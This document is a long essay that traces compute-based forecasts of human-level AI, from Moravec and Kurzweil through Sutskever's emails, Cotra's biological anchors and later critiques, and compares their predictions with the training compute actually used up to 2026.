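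This is close to Moravec's argument in the 1970s that faster computers help people find the right programs. It is weaker than the scaling hypothesis, which Gwern attributed to OpenAI in 2020. Gwern thought DeepMind wanted compute mainly to find the right algorithms, but Sutskever's email shows that he wanted it for much the same purpose in 2017.

Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company, Tesla, made the strongest statement in the emails. In January 2018 he wrote that computing power would be necessary "(and possibly even sufficient)" to reach AGI. He argued that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that anyone could quickly copy a published improvement, but few could match Google's computers.

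The founders did not expect to reach AGI mainly through language. In his June email, Sutskever called self-play a key path. In self-play, a program competes against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. OpenAI was using this method for the video game Dota 2, and in January 2018 Brockman still described self-play among many competing programs as the company's credible path. They gave language much less attention, although in December 2018 Altman reported fast progress on it and hoped for short stories and a good dialogue program the following year. GPT-2 was writing stories within two months, but a chatbot good enough to attract a mass audience did not arrive until 2022.

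### How the 2017 predictions turned out

Sutskever's emails contain unusually specific predictions:

| Prediction in June or July 2017 | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Master one-on-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | Beat the best human players in August 2017 |
| Solve the problem of images altered to fool a network | August 2017 | Still unsolved |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rolls balls | December 2017 | Altman was still planning to show this in December 2018 |
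| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not yet |
| AI proves a long-standing conjecture | July 2020 | Years late, but achieved by 2026 |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Beat the best university teams in 2025 |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Partly met by GPT-3, clearly by 2022 |
| Hardware for neural networks ten times faster every year | 2021 to 2022 | About ten times faster over the whole period |

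He usually predicted AI's capabilities correctly but got the timing wrong. The table's last row helps explain the timing errors. Nvidia's main AI chip improved about tenfold, from about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2017 to about 10¹⁵ in 2022, while his forecast implied an improvement of 10,000 to 100,000 times. Companies made up part of the difference by buying many more chips.

He also wrote that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment would use so much compute that, with the right algorithm, there was a real chance of waking up to AGI. He allowed another two to four years of experiments to find that algorithm, so his most optimistic dates work out to 2023 to 2025, which have passed without human-level AI.

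Sutskever's cost estimate was also too optimistic. In a July 2017 email, he asked for at most $12 million to increase OpenAI's graphics chips from 600 to 5,000, and thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Companies have since spent far more than that on AI. In a March 2024 statement, OpenAI (2024) said its founders had realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. Sutskever's July estimate was lower, at under $10 billion in total. Musk did write in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI made its statement while defending its change to a for-profit structure, so it had a reason to date the realisation early.

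### A doubling every 3.4 months

In May 2018 Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute* on OpenAI's website. They estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by self-play, in 2017. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling about every 3.4 months. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend might continue for some years and urged people to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018.

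Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys was growing only about 1.3-fold a year, by the figure Barnett later used, so developers would have had to increase their spending almost ninefold each year to sustain the trend. At that rate, the cost of a project would rise from $1 million to more than $50 billion within five years. Developers would have run out of money to continue the trend even if chipmakers had kept improving their products.

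The trend slowed soon afterwards. Gwern gives the training compute of GPT-3 as 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is the work of a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day), only twice the estimate of 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 appeared 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, and at the earlier rate compute would have grown 500-fold in that time. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined more than a hundred systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. *AI and Compute* was right that compute was growing much faster than Moore's law, but its rate depended heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of compute for its time.

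### The "big blob of compute"

People often cite a note by Amodei, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", as the clearest early statement of the scaling hypothesis. He usually dates it to 2017. In the 2023 interview he said that he had still not made it public and had shown it to only a few people. He had been partly inspired by the physicist Leo Szilard, who kept his early work on nuclear chain reactions secret. Amodei described the note again in February 2026, in an interview with Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Both times he recalled a list of seven factors that matter, but the lists differ:

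| Factor | 2023 account | 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Quantity of data | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of data | Yes | Yes, including its breadth |
| Length of training | No | Yes |
| A suitable training goal | Yes | Yes |
| A network design that suits the data | Yes | No |
| Numerical stability | Yes | Yes |

In 2023 he admitted that he had forgotten the seventh factor. His 2023 and 2026 accounts differ most importantly on network design. In the 2023 version, a poor design, such as an LSTM, can prevent extra compute from helping. In 2026 he summarised the hypothesis as the claim that clever new methods do not matter very much. The original text would show whether he had allowed for an invention like the transformer in 2017.

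The date is uncertain too. In 2023 he placed the note around the time of the transformer paper, which appeared in June 2017. In 2026 he said that GPT-1 had just come out, which would date the note to June 2018. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he dated his group's recognition of scaling to 2019 and 2020. He may have had the general idea in 2017 and found precise curves for language models later. But he told Patel that in 2019 he put the chance of scaling working at only about 50 per cent.

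These accounts, together with *Deep Speech 2* and *AI and Compute*, make it likely that Amodei believed in scale before GPT-2, but they do not show that he predicted what a model of a given size could do. Gwern, who counts him among a handful of early believers, knew of nobody who had made such a prediction in numbers.

### Marcus and the expected plateau

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, made the best-known case against relying on scale in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018). He listed ten weaknesses of deep learning and suggested that it might be approaching a wall. He wanted to keep deep learning but thought AGI would also require other techniques, such as symbolic AI. François Chollet, a researcher at Google, had already written in December 2017 that returns had begun to diminish in vision and speech. In September 2017 Hinton told the news site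 Axios that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation and that researchers might have to start again.

Marcus argued that people can learn a new idea from a definition, without thousands of examples. He invented the word "schmister" for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, and readers know at once whether they have one. GPT-3 could already use an invented word after a single definition, so Marcus was wrong that networks would be unable to do this, though he was right that training them takes enormous amounts of data. Amodei estimated in 2023 that a person encounters hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while models train on hundreds of billions or trillions.

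Marcus also doubted that networks could handle fine distinctions of meaning. "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" contain the same words but lead a reader to different conclusions about who is leaving whom. Today's language models easily distinguish such sentences. His warning that users cannot fully trust a network's answers has proved much more accurate, since models still produce false answers that sound confident.

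Progress did not stall as predicted. Chollet was right about diminishing returns in one sense, because a power law means that each additional image or hour of speech helps less than the one before. But developers increased data and compute many times over, and language models gained abilities that vision and speech systems had lacked. The case for other techniques is harder to settle. Developers now let models run programs and use proof checkers, which follow explicit rules, but the models are still large neural networks trained by backpropagation.

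### What the believers say now

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought AI was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He doubted that making everything a hundred times larger would be enough to transform what AI could do, because models still generalise much worse than people. By then he ran a company with less compute than its largest rivals, so he had a commercial interest in new ideas mattering more than size. But he had already told Beyer in 2015 that learning from less data was the great open problem, and he mentioned missing ideas in his emails of both 2016 and 2017.

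Amodei has changed his view less. In February 2026 he said he still held the hypothesis from 2017, and that training models longer with reinforcement learning was now improving them as steadily as training on more text had. He gave a 90 per cent chance that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center", though the value of the company he runs depends on such forecasts.

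Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people and calls this a puzzle, but he guesses that it will not matter. A model starts with random weights, while a child's brain starts with structure from evolution, so he compares training to something between evolution and a human lifetime of learning. He also draws on his experience with OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1 learned mostly from fiction and did not generalise well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2 did much better after training on a wide range of web pages. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise better in the same way as developers extend it from mathematics and programming to many other tasks.

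## 2020 to 2026: brain estimates against actual training runs

Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on how fast a computer must run to do what a brain does, not on how much calculation it would need to learn, which turned out to be the larger obstacle. The reason may be that forecasters expected machines to learn from experience as they ran. Turing wanted to teach a program like a child, Waltz thought a machine might need twenty years of experience, and the robots Moravec described in 1991 would correct their habits while they worked. Learning this way takes time but doesn't require a faster computer than running the machine does.

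Developers do most of a modern AI system's training before anyone uses it, and training requires running the system a great many times. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith's (2020) summary of his study, gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned from about 5 million games of Go. Fitting thirty years of experience into three months would take 120 times the computing power of a machine that learned at human speed.

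### A lifetime of calculation

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. At the 10¹⁴ operations per second that Moravec estimated from the retina, a brain performs

10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 10²³ operations

by the age of thirty. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, or about three such lifetimes. DeepMind had already used about one lifetime in 2019 for AlphaStar, which could play a single computer game.

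The close match for GPT-3 is partly a coincidence. A language model reads and writes text in word-pieces, which are words or parts of words, and GPT-3 needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each of them. With 175 billion weights and ten word-pieces a second, it runs at

175 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10 = 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s,

about 30 times less than Moravec's figure for the brain. But training takes about three times as much calculation per word-piece as running does, so GPT-3's training compute corresponds to about 300 billion word-pieces. Reading them at ten a second would take 950 years, about 30 times as long as the lifetime in the calculation. The two factors of 30 cancel out, and the extra cost of learning accounts for the remaining factor of three.

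The next table shows how long a computer as fast as the brain would take to train several models, using three possible values for the brain's speed: Moravec's 10¹⁴, the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought was probably enough, and 10¹⁷, the top of his main range.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | At 10¹⁴ per second | At 10¹⁵ | At 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 78 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 seconds |
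| GPT-2, 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 7 months | 3 weeks | 5 hours |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100 years | 10 years | 5 weeks |
| GPT-4, 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,300 years | 630 years | 6 years |
| Grok 4, 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 years | 16,000 years | 160 years |

The figures for recent models are outside estimates. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at roughly 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the middle of that range is 200 of Moravec's lifetimes. It gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but labels the figure speculative. In mid-2026 the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still that of Grok 4, made by Musk's company xAI, at about 5,000 lifetimes. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest models of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 25,000 lifetimes.

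If a lifetime of computation at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed were enough, GPT-3 should have matched an adult, but it fell far short. That could be because the brain is faster than he estimated, but that cannot easily explain Grok 4, which still lacked many human abilities after more than a lifetime's worth of training, even at 10¹⁷ operations per second. Either existing training methods produce less learning per operation than the brain does, or evolution gives children a large head start, as Amodei suggests.

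Moravec came closer than the others to seeing the problem. The factory computer he imagined in 1998, a thousand times as powerful as a robot's brain, would have run at about 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that speed, it would have needed five weeks to train GPT-3 and six years to train GPT-4.

### How firm is the figure for the brain?

Carlsmith's study grew out of arguments that Amodei had suggested as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's main range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, came from counting signals, and he compared it with estimates based on the retina and the visual cortex.

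He thought Moravec's figure for the retina was incomplete. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output better than earlier models suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The table shows both figures scaled up by a factor of a thousand to a million, depending on how one measures the brain's size.

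| Basis of the estimate | Retina, operations per second | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detectors | 10⁹ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Neural networks that imitate the retina's cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |

Carlsmith took the higher figures as only weak evidence that his own range was too low, because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires and he was unsure how they would scale up to a whole retina.

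Image recognition suggests a lower figure. The network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, so classifying ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can, takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has roughly 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so scaling up in proportion to neurons gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. This estimate is probably too low, because the visual cortex does much more than sort pictures into a thousand categories, and such networks make mistakes that people do not.

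Carlsmith put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent. He warned that the science was far from settled.

### Cotra's anchors

In September 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra released a long report on training through the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that its numbers were "very much in flux". She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model differs from human-level AI, though people often treat her dates as forecasts of the latter.

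Nobody knew how much training such a model would need, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI summarises them as follows, with the compute needed using the methods of 2020:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network about as powerful as the brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
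| Genome | The brain's speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 30 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the calculation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

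The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one that learns to run a company. Cotra's horizons range from one second to 10⁹ seconds, and she considered horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

The lifetime anchor is closest to the calculation based on Moravec's figure. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 32 years comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied that training runs as large as AlphaStar's had a good chance of producing transformative AI, and those runs had not produced it. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing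 power of a nematode worm.

Cotra then estimated when developers could afford each amount. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that spending would grow quickly until 2025 and then double every two years. She capped spending on one training run at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. The model gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that these results had roughly matched her beliefs at the time, but her own median had since moved to 2040.

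### The growth rate was too low

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thought Cotra had been right about most things, including the importance of compute and the growth in spending, but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 per cent.

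Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. According to Alexander, Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, while data from Epoch AI showed 10.7-fold growth. He also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in compute alone, so he may have mixed up two figures. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply that effective compute would grow only about 2.5-fold a year.

Cotra gave the most weight to the medium-horizon anchor, which is roughly 10¹¹ times GPT-3's training compute.

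| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow 10¹¹-fold | Date, counting from mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 28 | 2048 |
| 3.6-fold | 20 | 2040 |
| 10.7-fold | 11 | 2031 |

The lowest rate comes closest to Cotra's median, which suggests that 3.6 overstates the rate she assumed for the long run. But Alexander's main conclusion does not depend on this, because the actual rate brings the date forward by many years in either case.

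The 2030 figure comes from a later model. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's work to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's faster growth rates into Davidson's model and got about 2030, partly because he also raised the estimate of how much AI research existing systems could do.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had studied least. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, which found the equivalent of 1.7-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as image recognition, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. But even the original rate was too low, since Ho and colleagues later found the equivalent of 2.8-fold growth a year for language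 models. Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's task was easy and left less room for improvement than the hardest tasks do.

Some critics had spotted the weakness earlier. In 2022 the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the complicated model really depended on one or two numbers. He mainly criticised the assumption that Moore's law would continue, but he also noted that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress than the model did. He thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed growth rates instead of ranges.

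The anchors were strange, but they mattered less than one might expect. Alexander found that the highest and lowest largely cancelled out, and that using only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the result. He could not tell whether this was good design or luck. He concluded that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project".

### Kidneys, leaves and learning methods

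David Schneider-Joseph raised a different objection in a comment on the review, which Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to guess how efficiently the AI of 2020 used computation compared with the brain, and she estimated that it was about 300 times less efficient, give or take a factor of ten. Her evidence included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100 chip with that of the brain. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of this evidence had little to do with the learning methods of 2020 and would have produced nearly the same guess twenty years earlier or later.

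This objection is strong because another part of Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, which reduces it by a factor of 100 to 1,000 over twenty years. A method that gives the same answer throughout that period cannot measure how good algorithms are in a particular year.

However, the mistake would have a limited effect on the date. Even if AI had already been as efficient as the brain in 2020, removing the whole factor of 300 would bring the date forward by about six years at 2.5-fold annual growth, or two and a half years at the actual rate. Underestimating the growth rate affected the date more because that error compounds every year.

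### Spending grew faster than prices fell

Cotra also accounted for companies' willingness to spend more, which Moravec and Kurzweil had mostly left out of their dates. Both men followed the computing power that $1,000 would buy. The graphics card that reached Moravec's figure for the brain in 2018 could run GPT-3 at ten word-pieces a second if it had enough memory, but training GPT-3 on it would take about a century.

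Companies spent more on training runs instead of waiting for computing power to get cheaper. GPT-3 took about 660,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet had eight years earlier. If computing power per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, the rate Barnett used, AlexNet's budget would not have covered GPT-3 until about 2063. Even with the yearly doubling Moravec expected in 1998, it would have taken until about 2032.

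Before 2010, the price of computing was a reasonable guide to how fast training compute would grow. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* found that training compute grew about 1.5-fold a year in that period, doubling about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. Since 2010 it has grown 4.4-fold a year, mostly because of increased spending.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026) estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. Developers have spent the money partly on more chips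 and partly on running them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018.

According to Anthropic's accounts, cited in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include experiments and serving customers as well as training.

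Higher spending brought large training runs forward by decades, but the compute used in them cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute in the largest training runs. Developers can make up the difference for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Developers have less room to extend training runs, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and the largest models are on course to reach that limit around 2027.

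## Whether the forecasters had foresight or luck

By early December 2026, no AI system could do the whole range of mental tasks that people do, so every forecast of human-level AI either has missed its date or is still open. Some abilities, however, have advanced very far. In September 2026, AI reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026) reports both results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In April, the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with 80 per cent reliability, according to a measure from the research group METR.

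In July OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, because AI could not yet learn as it went or make itself smarter. Robots that can do most housework are still not ordinary products. Todd found no large effect from AI on economic output or employment.

### The case for foresight

In a 2020 essay on GPT-3, Gwern wrote that nobody in 2010 could have predicted the next ten years of deep learning except "a few diehard connectionists" whom the rest of the field considered deluded, such as Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei. Gwern had been a sceptic too. In 2004, the idea that more computing power would produce machine intelligence had looked like numerology to Gwern, because nobody had a general algorithm that would keep improving with more compute. By 2020 Gwern had come to agree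 with the connectionists: "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come."

Gwern's best evidence is Moravec's 1998 article. In it, Moravec predicted that AI would advance much faster in the next fifty years than it had in the previous fifty, once affordable machines were powerful enough. AlexNet later ran on two graphics cards that had cost $500 each at launch, in a computer worth about $1,500.

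The list of five is less convincing because none of them is known to have predicted by 2010 that ordinary neural networks would keep improving with scale for a decade. Moravec was not a connectionist and dismissed neural networks in 1991. Legg relied largely on neuroscience in 2009. Sutskever's earliest known written statement about scale is from 2012, and Amodei recalls coming to his view between 2014 and 2017. Schmidhuber comes closest, since his group wrote in 2010 that hardware might matter more than algorithms, but he had previously put his main hopes in other methods.

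The next few years were also hard to predict, even for those who understood the mechanism. Gwern thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many organisations' research plans, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Companies have since increased the compute in their largest training runs about fivefold a year.

Albanie revived Moravec's argument in December 2025 after a similar change of mind. Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision, but in early 2021 a simple system trained with far more compute made that work obsolete. Albanie reports that many senior engineers had the same experience in 2025, and warns that people who bet against Moravec have tended to miss the big trends. But Albanie praises Moravec's 1976 essay without mentioning that it wrongly predicted affordable human equivalence by 1986.

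### What they got right apart from the date

A date can be right by accident, so it helps to compare what the forecasters expected in other respects.

| Forecaster | How AI would come about | Which abilities would come when | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Right that faster computers help people find methods, wrong about robots and neural networks | Right about mathematics and physical work, wrong about conversation | Expected cheap computers, not huge budgets |
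| Kurzweil | Mainly expected people to copy the brain | Better on speech and translation than on virtual presence | Expected a $1,000 computer |
| Legg | Right about generative models, wrong about which ones | Expected a system combining sight, hearing, movement and language by 2019 | Expected desktop computers, then a supercomputer |
| Sutskever | Right about large networks and data | Right about programming and proofs, wrong about robotics | Estimated less than $10 billion of hardware, far too little |

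The forecasters were most accurate about how computing power would lead to machine intelligence and least accurate about how much it would cost. The strongest evidence of foresight is Moravec's claim that faster computers would help researchers find methods. He gave reasons for it in the 1970s, McCarthy disputed its main premises at the time, and later experiments broadly support it. Sutskever's belief in large networks was more specific, but by 2012 he had AlexNet as evidence.

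Peter Norvig's experience at Berkeley shows why such evidence was hard to get earlier. Around 1981, he and other graduate students heard Hinton speak and built their own neural network. It learned a toy problem, but on the first real problem it ran overnight and for another day without reaching an answer, so they gave up. Gwern estimates that the attempt used at most 8 × 10⁹ FLOP, which a leading AI chip of 2020 could do in about a millisecond. LeCun's 1989 network for recognizing digits needed about seven times as much computation.

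In a draft linked to a 2019 newsletter, Gwern asked whether people who had ignored neural networks were "wrong, or just unlucky". Finding the right techniques early would have taken many failed runs on supercomputers, so connectionists could not have offered compelling proof in advance. If that is right, the sceptics were not unreasonable, and the early believers in neural networks were relying partly on faith. Moravec's argument about experiments was better supported because it drew on his own work with slow computers.

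### Ninety-five dated forecasts

When many people make forecasts, some will be right by chance, and those are the ones people remember. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), for example, repeats Bill Gates's praise of Kurzweil as the best predictor of AI's future. It also notes that some independent reviewers score Kurzweil's predictions much lower than he does.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to collect forecasts systematically. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with advanced AI, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 dated predictions to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance.

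Thirty-four of the 95 forecasts, or 36 per cent, predicted human-level AI in 16 to 25 years. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had named a date within five years of their expected death, so the evidence did not support the theory.

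Only seven of the dates were later than 2100. If the other 88 were spread evenly between 1950 and 2100, any decade would contain about six of them. The real dates are not spread evenly, but with this many forecasts, several people will probably have named the right decade whenever human-level AI arrives.

People often cite the 2012 paper for another finding, that experts predicted no better than non-experts. It reported that 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts had chosen dates 16 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a spreadsheet error. Her main clue, described in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, was that the public dataset did not separate experts from non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, agreed that the conclusion was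 flawed and blamed a misunderstanding of the data. The overall share who chose dates in that range, 36 per cent, does not depend on who was an expert.

The tendency to predict machine intelligence in "about twenty years" does not explain the best-known compute-based forecasts very well. Moravec's date was 10 years away in 1976 and up to 50 years away in 1988, and Kurzweil's was 30 years away in 1999. Only Legg's 2009 forecast, 16 years away, falls in the favoured range. Someone who always says "twenty years" also has to move the date every year, but Legg kept the same most likely year for more than a decade, and Kurzweil has kept his date since 1999.

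Armstrong and Sotala had a stronger objection to what they called "Moore's law hence AI". They distinguished grind, meaning steady work whose pace people can estimate, from insight. Chipmaking is mostly grind. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then still open, depended on a new idea, so nobody could predict when it would happen. A forecast based on computing power therefore has to show that AI needs only grind, and most did not. Moravec did argue that faster computers make insights easier to find, but he could not say how much easier.

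### Does the brain tell anyone when?

Yudkowsky went further in 2021 and argued that forecasters can learn almost nothing about timing from comparisons with the brain. In his view the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much power they would need with that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available power but have no good way to measure the other two. As knowledge grows, the power required falls, and AI arrives when the rising supply of power meets that requirement. The brain is only one example of how much power a mind can need, and evolution produced it using very different methods.

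He compared this with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that intelligent machines will arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy differently from brains, and he thought they would use computation differently too. He also cited a rule he credited to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median forecast, published in 2020, was about 2050, which fits the rule.

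The energy comparison is too strong. Unlike more energy, more computation helps researchers find better programs, because they can run more experiments and train larger networks. But Yudkowsky was right that nobody could tell from Moravec's figure for the brain how much computation a future learning method would need. The later gap between the computation used in training runs and in a brain's lifetime confirms this.

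Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's work. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of the critique attacks assumptions about how AI will be developed that her report explicitly avoids. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still valued the method as a way to set limits on the date. This is a reasonable defence of a wide range of dates, though people mostly remembered the median.

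Yudkowsky also suspected that a GPT network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. He thought some new method would probably make Cotra's calculation obsolete before 2050. In February 2026, Scott Alexander concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that no such paradigm change had occurred and that progress had mostly followed predictable curves. The one exception since Cotra's forecast came around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more calculation before answering (test-time compute), but Alexander did not think this was big enough to count as a new paradigm.

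A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that test-time compute was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant. The critic argued that progress had sped up even though training GPT-5 probably took only a few times as much compute as GPT-4. Earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The critic also objected to Alexander's point that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors cancel out. By comparison, the critic said, an economist might give some chance to the second coming ending all economic activity and some chance to aliens multiplying it. These would cancel out too, but they would make the rest of the forecast hard to trust. Another commenter defended Cotra, arguing that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

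Alexander is closer to the truth about the paradigm, since today's systems are still large networks trained by backpropagation. But the critic has a point about the speed of progress, because a forecast that counts only training compute misses a second way to turn computation into ability. Alexander also gave Yudkowsky credit for his broader argument that AI would come before 2050, either because existing methods worked quickly or because people found better ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions that Yudkowsky offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

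By 2020 forecasters could measure the learning method itself instead of relying on comparisons with the brain. Gwern guessed that GPT-3's error in predicting text was about twice a person's and, by extending the measured curve, calculated that halving it would take 2.2 million times as much compute. Developers would reach that amount in 2027 if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, or around 2029 at the fivefold yearly growth that actually followed. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible, and a model that predicts text as well as a person may still lack other human abilities. But the method avoids much of Yudkowsky's objection because it does not depend on the brain's computing power.

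### How far a wrong estimate moves the date

Forecasters who use the brain can answer that even a bad estimate does little harm when computing power grows exponentially. If it grows by a factor g every year, an error by a factor k moves the date by

log k / log g years.

The faster the growth, the less an error matters:

| Size of the error | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year | Fivefold growth a year |
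|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 years | 3 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 20 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| 10,000 times (Carlsmith's range for the brain) | 27 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 10¹³ times (Cotra's lifetime anchor to her evolution anchor) | 86 years | 43 years | 19 years |

Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing speed differed by a factor of 200. Computers that doubled in speed every year would close that gap in less than eight years, so a wrong estimate for the brain would not have put their hardware dates far off.

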